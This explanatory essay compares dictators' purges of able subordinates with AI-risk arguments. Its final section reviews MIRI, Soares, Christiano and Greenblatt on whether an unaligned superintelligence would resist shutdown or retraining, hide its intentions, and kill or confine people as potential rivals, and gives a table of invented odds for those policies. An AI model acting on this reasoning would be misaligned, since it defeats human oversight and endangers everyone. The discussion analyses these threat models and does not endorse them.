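*Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, by Scharpf and Gläßel, is the most detailed study of careers. They collected records on all 4,287 Argentine army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served between 1975 and 1983 in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit that directed the abduction and killing of thousands of people. They examined how an officer's class rank related to his chance of joining the battalion, controlling for his army branch, age, training and the literacy rate in his home province.

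An average infantry officer had a 2.5 per cent chance of serving in the battalion if he had graduated at the top of his class and a 9 per cent chance if he had graduated at the bottom. (Scharpf and Gläßel call this a 360 per cent increase, but 3.6 times as high is an increase of 260 per cent.) The chance for an officer at the bottom could be anywhere from 5 to 14 per cent, but even at 14 per cent, most of the worst graduates never joined.

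Scharpf and Gläßel's explanation depends more on the officers' ambitions than on the rulers' fears. The Argentine army forced out officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion. Weak graduates had little chance of getting the advanced training they needed to rise, so they had reason to volunteer for unpleasant work that would prove their commitment, while strong graduates had better options. Officers could state a preference for the secret police battalion, but the general staff made the final decision. The regime may therefore have filled its secret police with weak officers because they were the ones who applied. Their later book, which Scharpf and Gläßel describe in *The Secret Police Playbook*, extends the argument to other dictatorships.

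The same records count against a simple version of the loyalty–competence tradeoff. Top graduates were much more likely to become generals, who are best placed to stage a coup. If Argentina's rulers had feared ability above all, they would probably have kept these men out of high command. But the army ruled Argentina as an institution, and a personalist dictator might have chosen differently.

China under Mao Zedong is closer to personalist rule. In *Mao's last revolution*, Bai and Zhou studied biographies of the Communist Party's Central Committee members from 1945 to 1982. An earlier version of the paper reports that mediocre members often replaced competent ones during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76. It argues that Mao had more to lose once the regime was secure, and that able colleagues now looked more like challengers than helpers.

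Ability and standing are hard to separate in Mao's purges. The political scientist Victor Shih explains in The China Project's *Victor Shih on ‘coalitions of the weak’ and how China is ruled* (2023) that experienced revolutionaries had large networks, which helped them govern when institutions were weak. They also saw themselves as the dictator's equals. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state whom Mao purged, had long been loyal to him. Mao may have purged such men because he feared their followers and their confidence, and lost their skills as a side effect.

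Later Chinese records suggest that rulers can reward skill while guarding against dangerous connections. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026) reports research showing that Chinese leaders promoted officers with combat experience more often when foreign threats were high, as they did after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But civilian officials with extensive military ties were significantly less likely to reach the highest party bodies.

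In a 2015 study of Chinese provincial leaders, Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim found that good economic performance improved a leader's chances of promotion more if the leader had connections to top politicians. This may be because top politicians have more reason to trust people with whom they share a past, and so can promote the able ones with less risk. If so, the tradeoff between loyalty and competence is worst for rulers who have few able people they already trust.

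The pattern of cabinet careers in Africa is also consistent with rulers fearing experienced subordinates. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, found that a minister's risk of dismissal at first rose with his time in office, then fell once he was entrenched. They argue that leaders' fears for their survival help explain why so many African governments have lacked competence. The risk could also rise at first because leaders need time to discover that a minister is bad at his job.

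### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to stop a ruler's outside enemies is also strong enough to remove him, a problem scholars call the guardianship dilemma. Suppose a strong army would defeat an invasion 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 50 per cent. Suppose also that the risk of a coup is 25 per cent with the strong army and 5 per cent with the weak one. The ruler is then more likely to survive with the strong army only if the chance of an invasion is above about 62 per cent.

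This calculation treats the risk of a coup as fixed. R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in 2015 that a serious foreign threat makes a coup less attractive, because generals who seize power must then defeat the enemy themselves. In their model, as Egorov and Sonin summarise it, the ruler appoints the most competent general and keeps him in check by underfunding him. According to Scharpf and Gläßel, a ruler in this model appoints an incompetent general only if he mistakes him for a competent one. But even a brilliant general may lose if he lacks troops and ammunition.

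Jack Paine revised the dilemma in a 2022 article by giving soldiers a second way to be disloyal. They can stand aside while outsiders bring down the ruler, as well as seize power themselves. A severe outside threat then gives the ruler reason to prefer an able army only if its soldiers would suffer badly under the outsiders. Officers will fight if they expect revolutionaries to shoot them, but professional officers may not if they expect a new government to keep them on. A ruler who faces mass protests may therefore do better with a less capable army whose officers depend on him. The skilled minister in Zakharov's model reasons in the same way.

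During the 2011 uprisings, Egypt's army let protesters force out President Hosni Mubarak and kept its own privileges. In Syria, many soldiers deserted, but the units under Alawite officers mostly fought for Bashar al-Asad, whose fall would have endangered those officers and their families.

### Iraq's war with Iran

Political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined the military cost of coup-proofing in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). She compared North with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their war of 1980–88. For each army, she studied promotions, training, command arrangements and the handling of information, and assessed how well its units fought. A regime that fears a coup tends to promote loyalists, limit realistic training, keep decisions at the top and discourage officers from talking to one another. These measures make it harder to organise a coup, but also to coordinate tanks,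 artillery and aircraft in battle.

Wealth and weapons cannot easily explain her results. South Vietnam had generous American aid and equipment but generally fought less well than the North. She also tracks changes within a single army, and Iraq is especially useful for this because the same ruler stayed in power throughout the war but changed how he ran his army.

Saddam Hussein had routinely dismissed competent officers and promoted others mainly for their loyalty, and in the early years of the war with Iran his army could carry out few complex operations. In February 1986 Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula, at Iraq's southern tip. According to Sudduth, Saddam came to see that if he lost the war, either the Iranians or his own frustrated officers could remove him from power. He began to promote officers on merit and to encourage training and communication among commanders. The army's performance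 improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988. In April 1988 it retook al-Faw in about two days and won several more battles before the war ended that August.

The speed of the improvement suggests that coup-proofing had been holding the army back. Iraq could not have raised a new generation of officers in two years, but it could let the existing ones train and talk to each other. But Iraq also enlarged the Republican Guard, used chemical weapons heavily and received American intelligence, while Iran was running short of equipment and volunteers. These advantages probably contributed to the victories, although poison gas alone does not enable an army to coordinate a large offensive.

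Saddam's change of course also complicates the usual tradeoff between loyalty and competence. Weak commanders had become a reason to fear a coup, because they were losing the war with Iran and angering the officers who had to fight it. When the war ended and that danger passed, he went back to protecting himself from his army. The army performed badly against the American-led coalition in 1991, though it would probably have lost anyway.

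### Purges and the decision to go to war

A ruler who has purged his generals has a weaker army, which should make him more cautious abroad. But he also has fewer people around him who could punish him for losing a war. Sudduth argues that these effects work against each other, so purges do not simply make war more or less likely.

Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 shows how a purge can free a ruler to take risks. He had already removed potential rivals, and he invaded without seriously consulting his senior officers. His army suffered a devastating defeat, yet he kept power for another twelve years. Sudduth concludes that Saddam's indifference to failure was justified. Egorov and Sonin instead attribute the invasion to a frightened ruler who had surrounded himself with people who could not advise him well. Both accounts may be partly right, since a ruler could be secure against his own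 elite and badly informed about his enemies.

Because removing experienced commanders weakens an army, a ruler can be expected to avoid doing it just before a major war he is planning, and to avoid starting such a war just after he has done it. Stalin's purge of the Red Army does not contradict this prediction, because he did not want the war that followed. Amin is a harder case, because he purged his inner circle in 1978 and sent troops into Tanzania the same year. But he was pursuing mutineers and may not have planned a war.

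Sudduth finds across many countries that military purges in the past three years make an attempt to remove the ruler nearly 13 per cent less likely to succeed, which supports the first half of the argument. This is more favourable to purging than her earlier finding of no clear effect on coups, but it may partly reflect rulers' tendency to purge when they are already strong.

Fear of punishment does not always prevent a reckless war. General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina, whose army usually promoted its best cadets, ordered the invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though the junta he ruled with could remove him. It did so after Britain defeated the invasion.

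## Comparison over time: why Soviet and Chinese leaders stopped killing rivals

Soviet leaders continued to purge one another after Stalin died in 1953, and Chinese leaders did the same after Mao Zedong died in 1976. But within a few years of each death, the losers could usually expect to live.

| Country | Lost power | Leader | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1953 | Lavrenty Beria, police chief | Shot that December |
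| Soviet Union | 1957 | Vyacheslav Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich, Georgy Malenkov | Minor jobs, later expelled from the party; all lived past 85 |
| Soviet Union | 1964 | Nikita Khrushchev, party leader | Pension; died in 1971 |
| China | 1959 | Peng Dehuai, defence minister | Died in custody in 1974 |
| China | 1966–68 | Liu Shaoqi, head of state | Died in custody in 1969 |
| China | 1976 | Jiang Qing and the rest of the "Gang of Four" | Prison, two of them under suspended death sentences |
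| China | 1980–81 | Hua Guofeng, Mao's successor | Stayed on the Central Committee until 2002 |
| China | 1989 | Zhao Ziyang, party leader | House arrest until his death in 2005 |

### The Soviet Union after Stalin

Beria took charge of the police when Stalin died and began dismantling the terror. In April 1953 he circulated an order forbidding torture, and he reopened some of the cases the police had invented. His colleagues still feared him, because he controlled their bodyguards and probably had files on what each of them had done under Stalin.

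Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, reconstructs Beria's fall from archives and memoirs. Khrushchev and his allies thought it too dangerous just to vote him out. On 26 June they hid army officers near a meeting of the Presidium (the Politburo's name at the time), and the officers came in and arrested him. Several members apparently did not know he would be arrested. Anastas Mikoyan said he had agreed only to put Beria in charge of the oil industry, and Malenkov's draft speech for the meeting contained the same proposal.

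Party rules entitled Beria to defend himself before the Central Committee, but his colleagues kept him in an army bunker. They replaced the chief prosecutor and created a special court of eight judges, only two of whom had any connection with the justice system. One of the eight, General Kirill Moskalenko, had led the arrest and taken part in the investigation. The court sentenced Beria to death in December, and an officer shot him the same day.

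Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. Molotov later admitted that he and others had believed Khrushchev's warning of one without having time to check it. He said Beria was dangerous and they could not take the risk. This was a preventive purge, and over the next three years the new leaders also had several of Beria's associates shot, including Mir Jafar Bagirov, the former party chief of Azerbaijan.

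In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev as party leader. The defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, refused to accept the decision and used military aircraft to bring Central Committee members to Moscow, where they backed Khrushchev. Zhukov told them that Molotov and Kaganovich had approved 38,679 executions. People in the hall shouted "Butchers!" when he read out the insults the two men had written on a condemned commander's plea for his life.

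Khrushchev continued to purge potential rivals but no longer killed them. He told a party congress in 1961 that Kaganovich had telephoned him after the defeat and begged him not to do what Stalin would have done. Khrushchev made Kaganovich manager of a potash works in the Urals, sent Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan and appointed Molotov ambassador to Mongolia. Four months after the defeat, he dismissed Zhukov, who had saved him but was popular enough with the army to threaten him, and retired him on a pension.

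Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Khrushchev in October 1964 with the help of the KGB, the state security service. They gave him a pension and a country house, where he dictated his memoirs. Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, argues that the plot could easily have failed, because Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures and the plotters thought it highly risky. Vladimir Semichastny, who headed the KGB at the time, later claimed that Brezhnev had asked about having Khrushchev killed. Semichastny had a grudge, since Brezhnev dismissed him in 1967, but if his claim is true, sparing a fallen leader was not yet automatic in 1964.

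### China after Mao

Mao seldom had defeated colleagues formally executed, but some died of ill-treatment. Liu Shaoqi died in a makeshift prison in Kaifeng after his captors had denied him proper medical care. Peng Dehuai lost his ministry for criticising Mao's economic policy, but he lived quietly in Beijing until late 1965, when Mao sent him to Sichuan to help run a construction programme. Red Guards seized him there in December 1966, took him back to Beijing and beat him severely. He died of cancer in custody eight years later. Mao also purged Deng Xiaoping but treated him more gently. He let Deng keep his party membership, sent him to work in a tractor factory and brought him back to Beijing in 1973.

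Four weeks after Mao's death, his successor, Hua Guofeng, had the leadership's guards arrest the Gang of Four, the radicals around Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. According to Torigian, a vote in the Central Committee would have been too risky because the four had many supporters there. The army was on standby.

A special court tried the Gang of Four in 1980 and 1981. The indictment blamed them and the followers of Lin Biao, Mao's former deputy, for more than 34,000 deaths. The court sentenced Jiang Qing and one other defendant to death with a two-year reprieve, and judges later commuted both sentences to life imprisonment. Chen Yun, a party elder, had reportedly argued against executing Jiang, saying that killing people in party struggles would cause trouble for later generations.

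By then Deng was pushing Hua aside. In August 1977, while Hua still led the party, the whole audience at an army anniversary celebration had stood to applaud a giant portrait of Deng. Hua gave up the premiership in 1980 and the party chairmanship in 1981, but Deng did not imprison him. Torigian finds that Deng would not keep Hua in the leadership even as a symbol of stability, partly because he feared that leftists in the army would rally to Hua.

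Zhao Ziyang fared worse. He opposed using troops against the protesters of 1989, and the party kept him under house arrest for more than 15 years without a trial. He secretly recorded his memoirs on cassettes, and friends published them abroad after his death.

### Force and compromising files

Torigian argues that the winners of the power struggles after Stalin and Mao relied on personal prestige, damaging information about their opponents, control over which party body made the decision, and armed men. He calls such politics a "knife fight with weird rules". Many scholars think instead that a leader wins by offering the best policies or rewards to a defined group of supporters. Torigian rejects this explanation even for these years, when most of the elite hoped for collective leadership.

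The events of 1957 support him well. Khrushchev had lost his majority in the Presidium, so he had to move the decision to the Central Committee, and he needed Zhukov's help to do it. Policy differences between Khrushchev and his rivals were smaller than later accounts suggest. Molotov had headed a commission that cleared some of Stalin's victims, and Khrushchev had retreated from his own attack on Stalin. In January 1957 Khrushchev told guests at the Chinese embassy that he hoped every communist could fight as Stalin had.

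Khrushchev was probably not more popular than Molotov either. A Soviet newspaper editor told President Kennedy in 1962 that Khrushchev thought Molotov would have won a popular vote in 1957 by 95 per cent to 5. Zhukov's figures damaged Molotov's prestige as an old revolutionary, but Khrushchev had also sent people to their deaths under Stalin, so Zhukov was using the files selectively.

In a review, Shih calls *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* a major contribution and agrees with its finding that prestige and the ability to mobilise coercive agencies decided who won power struggles.

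Torigian explains who won these struggles better than he explains why the losers lived. He argues that even weak rules restrain a winner, because breaking them openly makes him less popular, and that because losers believe in the party, they rarely keep fighting from outside it. Both points may be true, but the Soviet party had similar rules and equally devoted members in 1937, when Stalin was killing much of its leadership. Rules and devotion therefore cannot by themselves explain why later leaders stopped killing rivals.

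### Testing the explanations

Soviet and Chinese leaders may have stopped killing rivals because they feared being killed next. Stalin's successors had good reason to fear another ruler like him. In October 1952 he had denounced Molotov and Mikoyan before the Central Committee, and historians generally believe that he meant to kill the older leaders. Many of the men who ran China after Mao had suffered in the Cultural Revolution. This explanation fits the timing in both countries. But Beria's colleagues had him shot because they feared him, so fear could lead to mercy only when a loser seemed harmless, or when killing him seemed likely to endanger the winners later.

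**Party control of the police.** After Beria's arrest, the leadership cut 8,704 staff from his ministry and made an army general one of its deputy ministers. In 1954 it placed state security under a committee, the KGB, which Kaganovich said the party would control more firmly. These changes made it harder for a police chief to threaten the leaders, but they did not stop a party leader from using the police to kill, as Stalin had. In 1957 Khrushchev had the support of both the army and the KGB, so he could probably have had his opponents shot. In China, the people investigating Liu answered to Mao's circle, so closer control from the top would not have saved him.

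**Collective leadership** explains why Khrushchev survived his fall in 1964 better than it explains the other cases. Brezhnev still depended on the colleagues who had helped him remove Khrushchev, and could not easily have killed Khrushchev without them. But if sharing power kept losers alive, they should have been safest when power was most widely shared. Soviet leaders shot Beria in 1953, when none of them dominated the others, and Khrushchev spared his opponents in 1957, just as he was escaping his colleagues' control. Torigian argues that neither Khrushchev nor Deng had any interest in sharing power. Li Rui, a reformist elder, called Deng "half a Mao Zedong", yet Hua remained free under Deng.

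In Egorov and Sonin's sparing equilibrium, winners spare losers who have never killed a rival, because the winners expect the same treatment if they later lose power. By this logic, Brezhnev had a reason to spare Khrushchev, who had let his own opponents live. Chen Yun's reported remark about later generations also closely matches the theory.

But the strict version of the model predicts the wrong outcome for both 1957 and 1964. Molotov and Kaganovich had helped Stalin kill their colleagues, and they, Malenkov and Khrushchev had all helped destroy Beria. By the model's rule, Khrushchev should have executed the men he beat in 1957, and Brezhnev should have executed Khrushchev in 1964. Perhaps the leaders did not hold Beria's death against one another because they had all taken part in it.

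An expectation of mercy also cannot explain how the mercy began, since Kaganovich's telephone call suggests he expected none. Khrushchev may have wanted to create that expectation. He had recently come close to losing power, so he had reason to care how winners treat losers. He also had little to gain from killing his rivals. Molotov and Kaganovich were in their sixties, and the party controlled their jobs, their homes and much of their contact with anyone important. In the Killing Game, a winner kills his rival to get a quiet period, but Khrushchev could get one by sending Molotov to Mongolia.

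The most plausible account is that Soviet leaders first found they could make a rival harmless without killing him, and that each winner who spared a rival made the next less afraid to do the same. According to Khrushchev's son Sergei, the night before Khrushchev lost office he told Mikoyan by telephone that nobody could have told Stalin to retire, and he took credit for the change.

Soviet leaders did not extend this restraint to everyone. In June 1958, with Moscow's consent, Hungary's Soviet-backed government hanged Imre Nagy, who had been prime minister during the 1956 uprising. Nagy's friends were unlikely to take power in Moscow, so Soviet leaders had less reason to fear revenge.

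### Xi Jinping's generals

Xi Jinping has removed most of China's military high command since 2023. Li Shangfu lost his job as defence minister in October 2023, after seven months, and the authorities also investigated his predecessor, Wei Fenghe. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli.

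A military court sentenced Wei and Li to death with a two-year reprieve on 7 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *Two former Chinese defense ministers handed death sentence with reprieve for graft* (2026). It convicted Wei of taking bribes and Li of taking and paying them. When the reprieve ends, the sentences become life imprisonment without further reduction or parole. Trivium China's *Former defense ministers handed harsh sentences* (2026) notes that legislators added this kind of life sentence to the criminal law in 2015 for exceptionally serious corruption.

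The suspended death sentences given to two Chinese ex-defence ministers are the harshest penalties for high-ranking officers in Xi's anti-corruption campaign, according to AFP's *China hands suspended death sentences to two ex-defence ministers for graft* (2026). They are also formally harsher than Jiang Qing's sentence, which did not rule out a later reduction. But they still leave both men alive. Such sentences often become life imprisonment, according to Michigan Public's *China gives suspended death sentences to 2 ex-defense ministers* (2026), and the court has already ruled that these will.

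The court convicted the two ministers only of bribery offences. Chinascope's *Former Chinese Defense Ministers Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu Sentenced to Death* summarises a commentary in the army's newspaper that said the cases also concerned political loyalty.

Zhang's fall was more surprising. He had long seemed to be Xi's closest ally in the army and was one of its few leading officers with combat experience (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026). On 28 August the legislature's standing committee removed him and Liu from the state military commission (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). On 21 September the party leadership expelled them and sent their cases to military prosecutors.

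The charges published in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) include forming cliques, disloyalty and taking bribes for promotions, but not plotting a coup. Officers who had bought their posts from Zhang would have owed their careers partly to him, which could have worried Xi even if nobody was planning a coup.

The Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 people in October, according to *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026). *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026) counts 16 military figures among them, including Zhang and Liu. *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. The total of 279 was down from 315 a year earlier and the lowest in decades.

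Chen Gang, a researcher in Singapore, told Loo that the party had expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members, which is unprecedented since China's economic reforms began. Stalin executed about 70 per cent of the members and candidates elected in 1934. Chen thinks the confirmed expulsions show the party's support for Xi, but they are weak evidence of it, because members had just seen what happened to colleagues whom Xi considered disloyal. Xi had warned in January about "two-faced" officials who voice support and then do as they please.

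Only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who joined the Politburo in October, remain active on the seven-seat military commission. He also helps oversee discipline in the armed forces, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). In November the army sent lecturers to explain the party's new discipline rules to more than 101,000 people. By early December the authorities had announced no trial or verdict for Zhang Youxia or Liu.

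Xi's record so far is further evidence against collective leadership as the explanation. He ended presidential term limits in 2018, and most observers expect him to start a fourth term as party leader in 2027. If collective leadership had been protecting the losers of power struggles, they should be in more danger now.

Xi's restraint is also hard to explain by a mutual expectation of mercy, because a ruler who does not expect to lose power has less reason to spare others. The Killing Game suggests that such rulers are the most tempted to kill. But Xi is 73 and has named no successor, so he may worry about how the next leader will treat his family and allies. Or he may see no need for executions, since a general in prison for life cannot command troops.

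China does execute officials for corruption. It executed Cheng Kejie, a vice-chairman of the national legislature, in 2000 for taking bribes, and Lai Xiaomin, the former head of a state-owned finance company, in 2021 for crimes that included bribery. Cheng held high office but had never been a contender for supreme power. Wei and Li may have benefited from a custom that protects former members of the military leadership, or their crimes may have been less serious. Xinhua's report on their sentences does not give the sums involved.

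### Are two countries enough?

Two countries are too few to separate these explanations, mainly because several things changed at once. When Stalin and Mao died, the survivors were rid of the man they had feared most, gained more control over the police and at first shared power. Any of these changes could have made killing less likely. The two cases are also not independent, because China's leaders knew how Soviet leaders had treated defeated rivals.

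More cases of spared leaders from the same two countries would add only modest evidence for one explanation over another. Suppose each loser has a 90 per cent chance of surviving under one explanation and an 80 per cent chance under another. If eight losers in a row survive, the evidence favours the first explanation by only about 2.6 to 1, and by less if each winner copied the one before.

Other Communist regimes offer better comparisons. In 1989 Fidel Castro's government in Cuba shot General Arnaldo Ochoa, a war hero, for drug trafficking. The party controlled the police there too, but Castro, the regime's founder, was still in power. In North Korea, Kim Jong-un had his uncle Jang Song-thaek executed two years after Kim's father died, so a dictator's death does not end the killing by itself. Power there had passed to a son rather than to a group of equals. Both cases fit the idea that killing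 stops when a dictator is succeeded by several survivors who fear one another, but they were chosen with that idea in mind, so they do not test it.

A better test would cover every defeated leader in every Communist regime and record who controlled the police, how widely leaders shared power and whether the loser had killed rivals. A suspended death sentence for Zhang Youxia would fit most of the explanations. His execution would be more informative, because it would suggest that the custom of sparing defeated leaders lasted only while no ruler was strong enough to ignore it.

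## Argument by analogy: would a superintelligent AI kill potential rivals?

Some AI researchers expect a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, to kill people for a reason that resembles a preventive purge. People who had built one such system could build another with different goals, so the first would have a reason to stop them even if nobody had started building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as part of a wider case that superintelligence would cause human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) condenses the book for general readers.

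Their argument resembles the reasoning behind many purges, and comparing the two shows which steps of the argument depend on facts about AI that nobody yet knows. Their case does not depend on the comparison with dictators, however, and MIRI itself lists overreliance on analogies among common mistakes people make about AI.

### The argument step by step

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level. It also argues that a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because companies want AI that can finish long, difficult tasks, and a system can do that only if it keeps finding ways around obstacles. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces to win, without hating its opponent.

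The next claim is that the AI will have the wrong goals. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs look right. This shapes how it behaves in training but gives them little control over what it will pursue once it has more options. If a superintelligence ends up with goals other than the ones people wanted it to have, it is unaligned.

Almost any goal would bring the AI into conflict with people who can interfere with it. If they shut it down, it can no longer pursue its goal, and if they retrain it, it will pursue something else. MIRI argues that the AI would therefore try to prevent both, even if it had no instinct for self-preservation.

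People could also interfere by building a competitor. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares concedes that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but says the next one people build could be a real problem for the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to secure all its infrastructure against future competitors, or to monitor everyone, because people would try to evade the monitoring. MIRI adds the condition that the AI has an easy way to eliminate all its rivals permanently.

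MIRI expects a superintelligent AI to have a large military advantage over humans. As a minimum estimate of its abilities, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments and construction would slow them down, but MIRI still expects them to be as far ahead of today's armies as today's armies are of medieval ones.

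By this argument, people would be in danger from the AI because of what they could do, even if no one was plotting against it. Young Soviet generals were in danger for the same reason, and were more likely to be shot than older men of the same rank.

The argument about rivals is only one of the reasons Soares and MIRI give for expecting extinction, and probably not the most important. An AI could use the matter and energy that people need to live, and its factories could quickly make the Earth too hot or too polluted for human life. MIRI expects the factories to do this even if the AI is too powerful to see people as a threat. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not intervene soon, and they could be right even if the argument about rivals were wrong.

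### Why others expect fewer deaths

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that an AI takeover has roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, not 99 per cent. He agreed that killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict. But he argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources for security.

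These figures limit what a very powerful AI could gain by killing people as potential rivals. Even if "serious trouble" meant losing everything, killing everyone would save the AI only about a billionth of what it could otherwise expect to have. An AI with no reason to keep people alive might still kill them for that gain, but one that valued human survival even slightly more than that billionth would let them live.

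Christiano thinks an AI may well care that much, because people do. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that societies willingly spend far more on preserving nature or helping strangers they hardly care about. Soares replies that making an AI care even a little is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

An AI that cared a little about people might also act on that concern in ways they would hate. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the book's online supplement, suggests that it might edit people to suit its other preferences, or put digital copies of their brains in a simulation and ignore them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. These examples weaken the hope that slight concern would give people a good life, but some of the outcomes would leave people alive.

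Ryan Greenblatt has tried to put numbers on the different causes of death. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he supposes that unaligned AIs have taken effectively all power, and estimates that about half of all people would then die on average, with a 25 per cent chance that everyone would. His estimate of extinction has three parts:

- 15 per cent from industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable
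- 4 per cent from AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition
- 5 per cent from the takeover itself, including killings that help the AIs keep power afterwards, if industrial expansion does not kill everyone

Killing potential rivals belongs in the last group, so in Greenblatt's view it accounts for at most about a fifth of the risk of extinction. It matters more for deaths short of extinction. If industry does not kill everyone, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of all people on average. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The numbers are guesses, more useful for comparing the causes than for predicting how many people would die.

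Greenblatt thinks an AI's slight concern for people would probably be enough to save most of them from industrial expansion, because protecting them would delay the expansion by less than a month or so. He doubts that slight concern would save many people during a takeover, when an AI could lose everything by showing restraint.

One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that slight concern for something does not lead an agent to devote a small share of its resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than one apple in every hundred purchases. Similarly, if saving the Earth meant giving up a galaxy it could have colonised, an AI might always choose the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, which people often show. This clarifies his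 claim but does not establish that an AI would be willing to do so.

### When killing would be the safest choice

Soares and his critics agree that much depends on how strong the AI is. The invented figures below show an AI's chance of losing power under three policies.

| The AI's position | Leaves people free | Confines or monitors people | Tries to kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs people to run power stations and factories | 10% | Not yet possible | 30% |
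| Can manage without people but cannot watch them reliably | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Vastly stronger than people | 0.1% | Less than one in a billion | Less than one in a billion |

Killing is clearly the safest policy only in the middle row. In the first row, an attack would be more dangerous to the AI than waiting. Similarly, in Sudduth's theory of purges, a ruler waits to dismiss his officers until they are too weak to strike back. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its intentions until it can attack decisively.

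In the last row, killing and confinement are about equally safe for the AI, so it would choose between them on other grounds. It would then have little reason to fear people as rivals, but it might still kill them through industrial expansion if it did not care about them.

Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the AI would spend little time in the middle row, so the argument about rivals would apply only briefly. But the AI would need to attack only once, so even a short period could be enough.

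### Doing without subordinates

Dictators cannot kill everyone who might replace them, because they need able subordinates. Stalin removed most of his corps commanders and then had to fight Germany without them. An AI that could do its subordinates' work itself, or have copies of itself do it, would lose much less by killing people, which makes killing more likely.

Tom Davidson and colleagues made a related point about human leaders in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. A leader who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. The report argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems, loyal only to him, could replace these people and let him stage a coup with almost no human support. Replacing soldiers with AI would also remove a protection against an AI acting for itself, since it would not need human soldiers to obey its orders. The leader would be in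 danger too, because he would depend on AI systems that might not really be loyal.

MIRI likewise rejects the idea that an AI would keep people alive as workers or trading partners. It compares humans to horses, which people stopped using for transport once they had cars. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the book's supplement, states that people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem.

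An AI would not reach this position at once, however. While it still needed people to mine metals, repair machines and make chips, killing them would be self-defeating. Greenblatt adds that sparing people could help it keep human allies during this period. An AI is therefore less likely to kill people while it depends on them, though it would have reason to end that dependence as soon as possible.

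### What an AI would lose with power

A ruler who loses power may be killed, so he may purge his rivals to protect himself. An AI would face a similar threat if people could delete it or change its goals. According to MIRI, it would resist this even without fearing death, because deletion or new goals would stop it from achieving what it was trying to do.

In the Killing Game, fear of execution can make rulers more merciful, because the next winner spares a loser who has never killed a rival. An AI may have no such reason for restraint, which would make it more likely to kill. If people regained control of an unaligned AI, they would probably shut it down whether or not it had killed anyone. It could not expect the comfortable exile or return to office that Venezuela's defeated presidents could.

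People could try to change this by offering to preserve an AI that surrendered peacefully and to give it some of what it wanted. Greenblatt mentions that AIs that value the near future more would be more willing to accept deals with people. But such an offer creates a commitment problem like the one between a dictator and his allies, because an AI that surrendered could not force people to keep their promise.

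Greenblatt and Christiano also suggest that other powers, such as aliens who cared about human survival, might reward an AI for sparing people. The AI would then have an incentive similar to the one in the sparing equilibrium, where a good record protects the loser. This hope is very speculative because nobody knows whether such powers exist, and Soares thinks they would be more likely to trade for stored copies of human minds than to save living people.

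An AI may also plan much further ahead than any dictator. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing power each year becomes about 2 per cent over 20 years, but 63 per cent over a thousand. A ruler in his sixties can ignore a yearly risk that small, but an AI that cared about the distant future could not. Planning further ahead therefore also makes killing more likely, although the AI's yearly risk from people should fall as it grows stronger.

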